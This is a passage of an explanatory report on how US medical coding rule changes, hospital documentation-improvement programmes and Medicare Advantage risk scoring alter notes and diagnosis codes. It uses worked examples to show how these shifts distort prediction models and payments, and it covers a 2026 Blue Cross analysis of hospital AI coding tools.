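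Four months is a short time to change how people write, but a longer study also found no drop in average note length. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, analysed 1.7 billion outpatient notes for Epic's research arm. The average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, while the average time spent writing it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. About 40% of clinicians did shorten their notes.

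Results from Cerner, Epic's main competitor, were similar. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, found that 18,392 doctors in four specialties spent 7 to 16 seconds less on documentation per visit a year after the change. Documentation time was already falling, so the rule change may not account for the whole reduction. Maisel and colleagues compare the saving with a CMS forecast of 19 seconds, although the AMA's overview gives CMS's forecast as 6.6 seconds.

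Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Of these, 84% reported less effort on the review of body systems, and 41% reported less on the history of the illness and the examination. About a quarter reported more effort on the assessment and plan. But measured documentation time fell by only about a minute per visit, which could have been chance, and the doctors who felt they had saved effort had not saved more time than the others. Some of them may have used the time freed from other parts of the note to explain their reasoning.

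One of Apathy's team, writing for the health policy institute Penn LDI, suggested that notes stayed long because clinicians develop their writing styles over years of practice and may need more time to change them. In slides, Apathy adds that a note is a legal document, which gives doctors a reason to keep a normal finding even when it no longer earns anything, and calls for new templates. An editorial on the study cautioned that the study's data could not show why note length and EHR time had stayed the same, according to Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022).

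The evidence is strongest for templates and copying. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues found that organisations whose notes got shorter had cut back on copying and text-insertion tools, while copying had increased where notes got longer. A large study of emergency notes found a similar pattern. In January 2023, one health system revised its standard emergency template to fit the new rules and made the review of body systems optional. EB Medicine's *Did the New CMS 2023 Documentation Guidelines for Emergency Medicine Reduce Note Bloat?* reports that the average note fell to 1,195 words, 872 fewer than before. Writing time hardly changed (4.80 minutes before, 4.44 after), presumably because most of the deleted words had not been typed by hand.

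There is less evidence about hospital wards. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, residents' notes grew by 21% in the five years before the 2023 change. Six months after the change, medical groups said documentation had become easier, according to Today's Hospitalist's *How’s it going with the new E/M inpatient coding changes?*, but their accounts don't measure how the notes changed.

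### Visit levels that rose at once

Billing changed much faster than clinicians' notes did. In Apathy's study, level 5 visits rose by 1.85 percentage points to 10.1% of the total, and level 3 visits fell by 2.41 points to 38.5%. Apathy attributes this difference in speed to organisations being able to change billing centrally, while thousands of clinicians each have to change how they write.

Bartelt, Piff and colleagues (2023), in *More New and Existing Patient Visits Coded at Level-of-Service Four*, give monthly figures for 368 million office visits:

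| Share of visits | January 2017 | December 2020 | January 2021 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patients, level 4 | 30.9% | 33.3% | 39.9% | 45.1% |
| New patients, level 5 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Returning patients, level 4 | 39.3% | 47.0% | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| Returning patients, level 5 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

Level 4 billing for new patients rose more in one month than in the previous four years. Billing for returning patients changed less, probably because of the old rules. Under those rules, a new patient's visit had to reach the required grade on all three components, but a returning patient's visit needed only two, so a limited examination was less of an obstacle to billing at a higher level.

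Other factors besides the rule also influenced visit levels. In the same month, Medicare raised its average payment for a returning patient's level 5 visit by 23.5%, which made that code more attractive. Levels had also been rising for years. In *Outpatient Visits Are Growing More Complex*, Schwartz, Claxton and colleagues (2023) found an increase between 2004 and 2021 in claims from large employers' health plans, even among patients with the same common diagnosis, such as a urinary tract infection. Allergists were still moving to higher levels four years after the change, according to ACAAI's *2024 Allergy Medicare E&M Coding Distribution*.

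The most useful study of the 2023 change is *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* (Coleska, Meeker and colleagues, 2025), which compared the first three months of 2023 with the same months of 2021 and 2022 in five emergency departments in the north-eastern US. Level 4 visits rose by about 7 percentage points and level 3 visits fell by about 8. The researchers used critical care codes as a control because the new rules didn't affect them, and their share of visits did not change significantly. They conclude that the rules caused the shift, not sicker patients. The control suggests that the share of very sick patients was stable, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. Trilliant Health's *Changes in Coding Intensity Suggest How Upcoding Is Happening Across Outpatient Settings* (2025) reports that level 4 visits also rose in national claims, from 32.5% of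 emergency visits in 2018 to 39.6% in 2023.

### Visit level as a measure of severity

None of these studies ran a prediction model, so the effects on models are inferences from the measured changes.

Claims data contain no vital signs, so a model trained on them might use visit level as a stand-in for how ill a patient is. Suppose such a model learned in December 2020 that new patients with a level 4 or 5 visit have a 10% risk of going into hospital within a year, and that other new patients have a 3% risk. With the visit shares that Bartelt, Piff and colleagues report, it would have predicted 58 hospital stays per 1,000 new patients. If the patients had stayed the same, it would have predicted 63 in January 2021 and 68 by June 2023, which is 17% too many. As with lactate orders, a model with many other inputs would probably make a smaller error.

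A single correction for the whole country would not fix this, because specialties changed by different amounts. Between the second half of 2020 and the second half of 2021, the median psychiatrist's share of Medicare visits at level 4 or 5 rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, while the median dermatologist's share fell. Correcting for the average rise would leave the model overestimating risk for psychiatric patients and underestimating it for dermatology patients.

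The level also means something different now. A doctor can bill level 5 for treating a dangerous illness or for spending 40 minutes with a returning patient who is well but has a lot of questions, and the code doesn't show which. Coleska and colleagues suggest that in emergency departments, a minor limb injury that used to be level 1 or 2 may now qualify for level 3 if the doctor explains why no X-ray was needed. A researcher who used these codes to track severity could conclude that emergency patients had become sicker in January 2023.

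Abolishing the observation codes can distort the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs. Suppose a hospital has 800 admissions and 200 observation stays every year. Counting admissions using only the doctors' visit codes would give 800 in 2022 and 1,000 in 2023. A model that correctly predicted 800 admissions in both years would seem to miss a fifth of them in 2023.

### Findings that doctors no longer write down

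The San Francisco survey and the revised emergency template both suggest that some normal findings are disappearing from notes. No published study appears to have measured which ones, or checked whether doctors have stopped examining patients or only stopped writing down the results. A model can't distinguish these two cases when the finding is missing from the note.

Losing some of this text does little harm, because observers in emergency consultations could not confirm much of it. If doctors now document only what they checked, the remaining findings should be more trustworthy.

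A phrase may also indicate a different risk under the new rules. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with fever and headache have meningitis, and 5 of the 10 have a stiff neck. Under the old rules, a template puts "neck supple" in the notes of the other 995 patients, 5 of whom have meningitis, a risk of 0.5%. Under the new rules, doctors mention the neck only in the notes of the 50 patients who worry them, including 9 of the 10 with meningitis. They record the 5 stiff necks and write "neck supple" for the other 45 patients, 4 of whom have meningitis. The risk among patients whose notes contain the phrase is now 8.9%, about 18 times what a model trained on the old notes would predict.

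A normal finding in a note has become a sign that the doctor suspected a problem. The opposite happens when a new template adds "denies chest pain" to every note, because the phrase then stops indicating suspicion. Retraining the model would solve the problem only until doctors' habits changed again.

### Text models trained on older notes

In the studies of note length, the average kept rising slowly after January 2021, and many doctors presumably kept their templates. This suggests that models using office notes did not face a sudden change. But some clinicians have trimmed their notes and others have added to them, so the errors of a model trained on notes from before 2021 may differ from one doctor to the next, which an average for the whole clinic would hide.

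A model is more likely to fail suddenly where a hospital revised its template to match the rules, as the emergency departments did in 2023. If the model counts words, hundreds of them would disappear from a typical note at once, most of them probably names of symptoms the patient didn't have.

The new rules also encourage doctors to write about diseases they have ruled out. Suppose that in an emergency department's older notes, the words "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) appear for 60 of every 1,000 patients, and 12 of those 60 have a clot. A model learns that the words mean a 20% risk. Doctors then start to explain why they did not order a scan, and the words appear in the notes of another 140 patients, none of whom has a clot. The model now predicts 40 clots among the 200 patients, but there are still only 12. A language model that can interpret "considered but unlikely" should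 do better than a model that counts words. But if its developers fine-tuned it on older notes, it may have learned that doctors name this disease mainly when they are worried about it.

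## Hospital programmes that raise the number of recorded diagnoses

US insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to the patient's diagnoses, so a hospital can lose money when a doctor treats a problem without recording it. Many hospitals run a clinical documentation improvement (CDI) programme to prevent this. CDI specialists, often nurses, read records during the stay and prompt doctors to write down diagnoses more fully and specifically.

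### From a low sodium to a higher payment

Suppose a 78-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. His blood sodium is 129 millimoles per litre, below the normal range of about 135 to 145. His doctor restricts his fluids and writes "Na 129, recheck tomorrow". US coding rules don't allow a coder to turn a laboratory value into a diagnosis, so the low sodium would not appear among his diagnosis codes.

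A CDI specialist, or software that scans the results, finds this and sends the doctor a query. The query lists the sodium results and the fluid restriction, with a question about what diagnosis, if any, they represent. The choices might be hyponatraemia (the medical name for low sodium), another condition, or nothing of clinical importance. Under professional guidance, specialists should not steer the doctor or mention payment. The doctor picks hyponatraemia, and the coder can now add it.

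The next day the specialist reads a dietitian's note that the man has lost 12% of his weight in six months and is barely eating. A coder can't take the diagnosis from the dietitian, so the specialist sends the doctor a second query, asking whether the man is malnourished and how badly. The doctor answers "severe malnutrition".

These answers can change the payment. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, explain that insurers assign each stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many of these groups have tiers, which pay more if the patient also has a complication or comorbidity (an additional illness), and often more again if it is a major one. Each tier has a weight, and the payment is roughly the hospital's base rate multiplied by that weight. Medicare revises the weights every October. With a base rate of $7,000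 and rounded weights close to Medicare's recent ones for pneumonia, the man's stay would pay:

| Diagnoses on the claim | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia only | 0.7 | $4,900 |
| Pneumonia and hyponatraemia | 0.9 | $6,300 |
| Pneumonia, hyponatraemia and severe malnutrition | 1.3 | $9,100 |

Only the most serious additional diagnosis counts toward the tier, so once malnutrition is on the claim, hyponatraemia adds nothing to the payment. It can still improve the hospital's ranking, because rankings often divide the number of deaths by the number expected under a statistical model for patients of the same age with the same diagnoses. If the two codes raise the man's expected risk of death from 6% to 12%, the hospital's expected total rises by 0.06 deaths, whether or not he dies.

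Both queries are legitimate. The man's sodium is low, and naming his malnutrition may lead someone to treat it, but he was just as ill before the doctor answered the queries.

### Sepsis in codes and in clinical data

Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data*, tested whether the number of sepsis diagnosis codes can rise when sepsis itself has not become more common. They counted cases at 409 hospitals, first using the diagnosis codes for severe sepsis and septic shock, and then using clinical data. The clinical count required a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and a sign of organ failure, such as the need for a ventilator or a sharp rise in creatinine.

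Between 2009 and 2014, sepsis rose by 10.3% a year (more than 60% in total) when counted by the codes, but by only 0.6% a year when counted by the clinical criteria, a rise that could have been chance. Deaths fell by 7.0% a year among patients with the codes, about twice as fast as the 3.3% among those who met the clinical criteria, as one would expect if coders were adding milder cases. The clinical criteria are imperfect because they depend partly on what doctors order. But to hide a large real increase, ordering would have had to change by almost exactly the amount needed to offset it.

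*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* suggests that coding became more thorough because clinicians and coders were more aware of sepsis and hospitals had a financial incentive to record more severe illness. It adds that the US codes for severe sepsis and septic shock were introduced only in 2002, and that chart audits suggested hospitals were still underusing them.

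The number of coded diagnoses can also fall while illness becomes more common. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis identified from clinical records rose from 623 to 756 cases per 100,000 people between 2009 and 2018, while two methods based on diagnosis codes showed it falling by 2.9% and 4.0% a year.

There is good evidence that hospitals have under-recorded sepsis. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, a Swedish study, used record review and found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019. Explicit sepsis codes identified it in 1.0%, and a broader set of codes in 1.4%. A programme that tripled sepsis codes in such a hospital might make its data more accurate.

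Malnutrition is an example of the opposite error. In 2020, the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals had incorrectly billed 173 of 200 Medicare claims that included a code for severe malnutrition.

### The Blue Cross analysis

AI can make the search for uncoded diagnoses much faster. Software can check every result and note in a patient's record, while a CDI department may have time to review only some patients' records. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, estimated that a sharp increase in patients coded as complex had added $942 million to its member companies' spending between 2023 and 2025.

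According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association used de-identified claims from those companies and traced about 70% of the sum, roughly $650 million, to secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher payment groups. It noted that such a diagnosis can be based on a single laboratory value, which makes the diagnosis easy for software to find. One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, said that anaemia diagnoses had risen significantly without a corresponding rise in blood transfusions.

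The September analysis builds on earlier work for the association, including a March 2026 study by Wennberg and colleagues that describes the method in more detail. They took hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only the payment groups with tiers. They then compared the actual cost with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. For example, if a simple stay costs $10,000, a complex one costs $15,000, and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%, the cost attributed to the change is 50 × $5,000 = $250,000, excluding any increase in prices.

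On its own, this calculation can't distinguish fuller coding from sicker patients. Wennberg and colleagues therefore checked whether treatment had increased along with the diagnoses, using anaemia from blood loss in women who had given birth. They compared hospitals where this code had grown by more than 30% with the rest:

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
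| Anaemia code, fast-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates rose by half in the fast-growth hospitals, although the study describes them as relatively flat. Use of the anaemia code tripled. Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron or monitor it, so the gap suggests that the additional cases were mild rather than false.

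An audit by one Blue Cross plan provides more direct evidence of false diagnoses. It examined a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for anaemia. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients had anaemia that met the criteria. But the plan chose one of the most extreme systems in the country and used its own obstetrician, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

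Across all types of stay, the complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. The fast-growth hospitals started lower, which fits the idea that they had been under-recording. But they ended higher, so catching up can't explain the whole rise unless their patients were sicker or the other hospitals were still under-recording.

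The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker still. Wennberg and colleagues show that it coincided with the spread of AI tools, but they did not compare hospitals that had the tools with hospitals that didn't. They also cite research showing that coded severity was already rising between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI. Ordinary CDI work could also produce a sudden jump. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all CDI departments review maternity cases, but those that do often record anaemia from blood loss. A hospital that started reviewing maternity cases would therefore probably record much more of it, even without AI.

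*AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) presents the September estimate as the cost of AI. Chalker was more cautious, saying that many factors contribute and that the findings suggest AI tools play a role. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Chalker's colleague Razia Hashmi thought AI-assisted overcoding was the more likely explanation, but acknowledged that there "may be an element of correct coding".

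The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has an interest in the question because its members pay these bills. Its analysis doesn't name the hospitals or the software, and doesn't establish that any particular diagnosis was wrong. In March, the association's announcement *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs* put the additional inpatient spending at roughly $663 million nationwide. The September figure is larger, although it covers only Blue Cross companies. The difference could reflect faster growth in coding, the later period or a change in method.

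### The hospitals' and software companies' replies

The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context and that patients are now older and more complex. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month earlier, the association had argued that hospitals have sicker patients because simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, and that changes to coding rules have led to more specific diagnoses. It also said that hospitals have legal duties to code correctly and people who check what the software proposes.

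These explanations are plausible, but the main statistic supporting them is weak evidence. The fact sheet uses hospitals' case-mix index to measure how ill their patients are, and reports that it rose about 5% from 2019 to 2024. The index is the average weight of a hospital's payment groups. It rises both when patients are sicker and when doctors answer more CDI queries, so the increase could have come from either.

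The hospital association also accuses insurers of inconsistency. It says they use automated tools to cut payments for complex cases, but when their own income depends on how sick their members are, as in Medicare Advantage, they argue that those members are sicker.

Companies that sell billing software say their tools correct years of under-documentation, and they blame the payment system for the dispute (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). When the March study came out, an expert on the hospitals' side similarly told HFMA (2026), a US association for healthcare finance staff, that the increase reflected more accurate documentation. The Swedish sepsis study shows how much hospitals can under-record a condition, though under-recording of sepsis doesn't prove under-recording of anaemia.

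Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the additional diagnoses are legitimate and were missing before, but that some raise the payment without changing the patient's care. An example might be an untreated sodium level of 134, where insurers and hospitals can agree on the measurement but disagree about whether it should be coded as a diagnosis.

### More codes in a prediction model

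A prediction model can fail after a clinical documentation improvement (CDI) programme starts, even if every additional code is correct. The model learned the risk linked to a recorded condition from patients whose doctors documented it before the programme. CDI adds patients whose doctors would previously have left the condition out, and their risk may differ.

Many models summarise a patient's other illnesses in a comorbidity index, which gives points for each diagnosis on a list. The original Elixhauser index, for example, includes electrolyte disorders and weight loss, so the two queries about the man with pneumonia could add two conditions to his total. A model that runs at the bedside would not use these codes until his next admission.

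Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients a year. Doctors record hyponatraemia (low blood sodium) in the 100 worst cases, and 20 of those patients die. Of the other 900 patients, 45 die. A model learns that the risk of death is 20% with the hyponatraemia code and 5% without it. A clinical documentation improvement (CDI) programme then adds the code for 200 patients with mildly low sodium, whose risk is also 5%.

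| | Before CDI | After CDI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 100 | 300 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Deaths the model expects | 65 | 95 |
| Actual deaths | 65 | 65 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The hospital now appears to have a third fewer deaths than expected, although the same number of patients died. Hyponatraemia appears to be three times as common and half as deadly as before. Researchers who compared mortality before and after the programme began could easily mistake these changes for better care.

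Updating the model removes the advantage only if all hospitals code alike. Suppose all hospitals but one adopt CDI, and the developers retrain the model on data from those that did. The model now assigns a risk of 10% to patients with the code and 5% to patients without it. The remaining hospital has identical patients but still codes only its 100 worst cases, so it has 55 expected deaths and 65 actual deaths, a ratio of 1.18. It looks worse than the others because it has no CDI programme, which gives it a strong reason to start one.

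The same problem arises when the diagnosis is the outcome being predicted. A model trained in 2022 at the fast-growth hospitals would have learned to predict anaemia in about 4.0% of maternity patients. By early 2025 it would have seemed to miss two thirds of the cases. Retraining on claims from all the hospitals might make the problem worse, because whether a woman has the code now depends heavily on where she gives birth. If the model's inputs identified the hospital, directly or indirectly, it would partly be predicting how thoroughly the hospital's staff look for billable diagnoses.

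An incorrect code can also affect later predictions. Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, a company that makes AI software for healthcare administration, told CNBC that diagnoses can become part of a patient's medical record, and she worries that people trust AI-generated information too much. If software proposes severe malnutrition and a busy doctor accepts it without checking, a model may count the diagnosis as a past illness years after the payment that prompted it.

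## Diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare cover in place of the government's own scheme, traditional Medicare. An insurer can gain for a whole year from one extra diagnosis, even if nobody treats the condition, whereas a hospital gains from a coding query only once, when it bills for the stay. The share of eligible people in these plans rose from 37% in 2018 to 55% in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

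Medicare pays an insurer a set amount for each member, with more for members who have higher risk scores. The score comes from a prediction model that estimates a person's spending from their age, sex and the previous year's diagnoses. CMS trains this model on claims from traditional Medicare, which pays most doctors by procedure and so gives them little reason to list every diagnosis.

### One member's score

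The model sorts diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), each with a fixed weight. They are "hierarchical" because only the most serious category in a family of related conditions counts. The formula is:

score = (demographic weight + HCC weights + interaction weights) ÷ normalisation factor × (1 − 0.059)

The normalisation factor keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at about 1 as recorded diagnoses increase. The final term cuts the score by 5.9%, the legal minimum, because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does.

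*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, calculates the 2026 risk score of a fictional patient, Mr Smith, who is 73 and lives at home. His plan receives $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1. The second column shows what happens if the plan searches his medical record and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

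| | Original diagnoses | Obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Having both diabetes and heart failure | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | 0 | 0.186 |
| Total | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Score after normalisation (÷ 1.067) and the 5.9% cut | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

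(KFF prints the heart failure weight as 0.336, but its total is correct only if the weight is 0.360.) The extra code raises the insurer's payment by $1,968 a year, or 18%, although Mr Smith's health is the same in both columns.

Medicare can overpay even when every added diagnosis is correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare cost $10,000 a year each, and the other 100 have a disease that raises their cost to $14,000. Doctors record the disease in only 60 of the 100. The other 40 raise the average cost of people without the code to $10,170, so the model learns to predict that amount for anyone without the code and $14,000 for anyone with it. A private plan with 1,000 identical members records all 100 cases. The model predicts about $10.55 million for these members, who cost $10.4 million, because it counts the extra cost of the 40 additional cases twice, in the predictions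 for those 40 members and in the predictions for members without the disease.

### How plans find more diagnoses

In a chart review, an insurer's staff or software search members' medical records for diagnoses that are missing from doctors' claims. The insurer can use its own data to choose which records to search, such as an insulin prescription that suggests diabetes. MedPAC found that chart reviews were the only source of 9.0 million HCCs in 2022, and that these led to about $24 billion in payments the following year.

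A health risk assessment is a questionnaire and check-up, done at a yearly wellness visit or in the member's home, and it sometimes relies on what members say about their illnesses. These assessments were the only source of another 5.7 million HCCs in 2022, worth $15 billion. Home visits accounted for about a fifth of that sum and wellness visits for the rest. MedPAC puts the combined effect of chart reviews and assessments at $34 billion, which is less than the sum of the two figures, presumably because they overlap. That was about half of the effect of heavier coding in 2023.

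Some insurers also pay doctors to confirm a list of suspected diagnoses, and some share payments with medical groups, which then earn more when risk scores rise. MedPAC cites a study by Meyers and colleagues of primary care doctors who joined corporate practices, mostly in Florida, Texas and California. The risk scores of these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients' use of care didn't increase to match, and scores calculated from their medicines didn't rise, so worsening health is an unlikely explanation.

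Coding can be heavier in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare without being false, because Medicare Advantage may record correct diagnoses that traditional Medicare would have left out. False diagnoses that are equally common in both programs don't add to the difference. But some Medicare Advantage diagnoses do lack support in the medical record. According to MedPAC, journalists obtained preliminary results of 90 government audits from 2011 to 2013, and 71 of the audits had found net overpayments.

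### Measuring the difference

Private plans and traditional Medicare may attract people of different health, so comparing their average scores isn't enough to measure coding intensity. Geruso and Layton's *Upcoding* (2020) avoids this problem by studying the average score of everyone in a county, whichever kind of cover they had. If healthy people move into private plans, the average in each group changes, but the county's average should stay the same unless plans record diagnoses differently.

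Suppose a county has 1,000 people with an average score of 1, and 100 of them, with an average score of 0.8, join private plans. If the plans code as traditional Medicare does, the county's average is still 1. If the plans raise their new members' scores by 10%, to 0.88, the county's average rises to 1.008. Geruso and Layton could therefore estimate the effect of coding from changes in county averages as plan membership grew. The method assumes that people in a county don't become sicker for unrelated reasons at the same time as they join plans.

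One study found that plan members had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC's summary of the results, scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after joining and about 2% faster in the second. This pattern fits diagnoses accumulating gradually better than it fits a single difference in health at enrolment.

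MedPAC uses a simpler method for its yearly estimates. It compares plan members with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility (Medicaid covers people on low incomes) and institutional status, such as living in a nursing home. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. The latest estimates are:

| Payment year | Share of the score from the new V28 model | Plan scores above traditional Medicare | Difference left after the 5.9% cut | Extra payments |
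|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | One third | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | Two thirds | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | All | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

Insurers vary widely around these averages. In 2024, coding intensity at the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. The same 5.9% cut therefore penalises some insurers and lets others keep most of their gains.

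### The insurers' objections

The Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, argues that MedPAC's new method doubled its estimate and counts differences in health as differences in coding. The method does depend on the assumption that people of the same age, sex and circumstances are equally ill on average. MedPAC replies that its previous method, once revised to account for more of members' characteristics, gave substantially similar results for 2007 to 2021. It also says that adding variables to the new method made little difference.

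A study by Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, used medical records and test results to check more directly how common several conditions were. After adjustment for age and sex, obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but diabetes was more common. However, a separate study found that plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Real differences in health are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

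Insurers also point to lower estimates from CMS. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, contrasts a CMS staff estimate of 1.5% to 2% with an earlier MedPAC figure of 10%. But as KFF explains, the CMS staff estimated how much of the difference would have remained in 2022 if the new V28 model had already been in force. MedPAC's 10% was for the old model Medicare was actually using.

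The two estimates are compatible. If 1.5% to 2% in 2022 grew at MedPAC's recent rate of 0.7 percentage points a year, it would reach 4.3% to 4.8% in 2026, slightly above MedPAC's figure of 4% for that year. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026) nonetheless cited the CMS analysis again in June as evidence against MedPAC.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS rejected MedPAC's higher estimates by keeping its payment cut at the legal minimum. The decision is weak evidence against those estimates, because CMS has kept to the minimum every year since 2014, while MedPAC's estimate of the coding difference left after the cut has ranged from 2% to 10%.

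MedPAC's projections can change a lot, which is a better reason for caution. In March 2025 it projected that plan scores would be 16% above those in traditional Medicare that year. A year later it lowered that figure to 12%, mainly because new data showed a larger effect from V28 and slower growth in coding. The Healthcare Leadership Council (2026) acknowledged that the revised estimate was more accurate but objected to MedPAC's separate estimate of favourable selection, the tendency of plans to attract people who cost less than their scores predict.

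Some of the dispute is about what MedPAC is trying to measure. Buck complains that its estimates ignore the value of private plans to their members. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* says MedPAC is asking how much more Medicare pays than it would if the same people were in traditional Medicare. A plan could offer good dental cover and still be overpaid for its members' diagnoses.

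### From V24 to V28

CMS phased in version 28 (V28) of the HCC model between 2024 and 2026 to replace V24. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* explains that V28 reorganised the categories around ICD-10, the current edition of the diagnosis codes, and removed several diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often.

One of these was angina pectoris, chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. The 20% of plan contracts that coded most heavily had recorded it 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. V28 also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications. Under V24, plans had an incentive to look for complications in members already diagnosed with diabetes, and they recorded diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did.

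V28 also greatly narrowed the category for vascular disease, which covers damaged or blocked blood vessels. In an example from MedPAC, adding a vascular disease diagnosis for an 80-year-old man with diabetes raised the yearly payment in 2022 by $3,620, from $8,010 to $11,630. Many of the codes that used to add this amount now add nothing, while morbid obesity still adds almost $2,000 to the payment for Mr Smith. Insurers therefore have good reason to have their chart reviewers look for different diseases.

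For 2027, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps V28 and the 5.9% cut but stops counting diagnoses from audio-only appointments and from "unlinked" chart reviews, which don't identify the visit where a doctor made the diagnosis. Unlinked reviews still count for members who change insurer. According to KFF, CMS expects the chart-review rule to lower average payments by 1.5%, though insurers could reduce the effect by linking more reviews to visits. The normalisation factor rises from 1.067 to 1.079, so Mr Smith's original diagnoses would give him a score of 0.902 instead of 0.912.

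CMS had also proposed retraining V28 on diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, instead of data from 2018 and 2019. AHIP (2026) supported newer data in principle but warned that the combined changes would underfund plans. CMS postponed the update to give insurers time to adjust, but acknowledged that the model becomes less accurate as it ages.

The proposed weights for lung and kidney disease were each about 14% lower than in the current version. CMS says the main reason for the differences between the two versions was heavier coding between 2019 and 2024 in traditional Medicare itself, the population used to train the model. When doctors record a condition in more people with mild cases, the average cost of a recorded case falls. Prices also affect the weights. The weight for skin conditions rose by 43%, but by only 10% when CMS repeated the calculation with lower prices for skin substitutes,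 a costly type of wound covering.

### Traditional Medicare's model applied to plan members

Researchers often use diagnosis codes from claims to predict costs, hospital admissions or deaths. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* explains that applying Medicare's model to private plans assumes that two people with the same recorded conditions are equally healthy, whichever kind of coverage they have. This assumption fails if one of them has a plan that searches every record for mild disease.

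Few studies have measured what this does to predictions. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026) did so most directly in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*, retraining the V28 model on a 20% sample of Medicare records from 2016 to 2022. Plan members in the study had 5.2% higher diagnosis-based health risk than people in traditional Medicare but used 20.7% less care, measured at standard prices. A model that predicts spending correctly in traditional Medicare would therefore overestimate plan members' use by about a third (1.052 ÷ 0.793 = 1.33).

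Coding explains only part of that error. Plans also attract people who cost less than their scores predict, and they restrict some care. Insurers' records of the care they provide are incomplete, so members appear to use less care than they did.

Carlin and colleagues then scored plan members with weights learned from each group. Weights from traditional Medicare gave an average score of 1.033 in 2022, and weights from plan records gave 0.941, or 8.9% less. This difference isn't a pure measure of coding either, because each model expresses spending relative to the average in its own group. It also varied with the score, from 2% near the bottom of the range to 12% at the 75th percentile and 5% at the 99th, so a uniform cut of 5.9% can't correct it.

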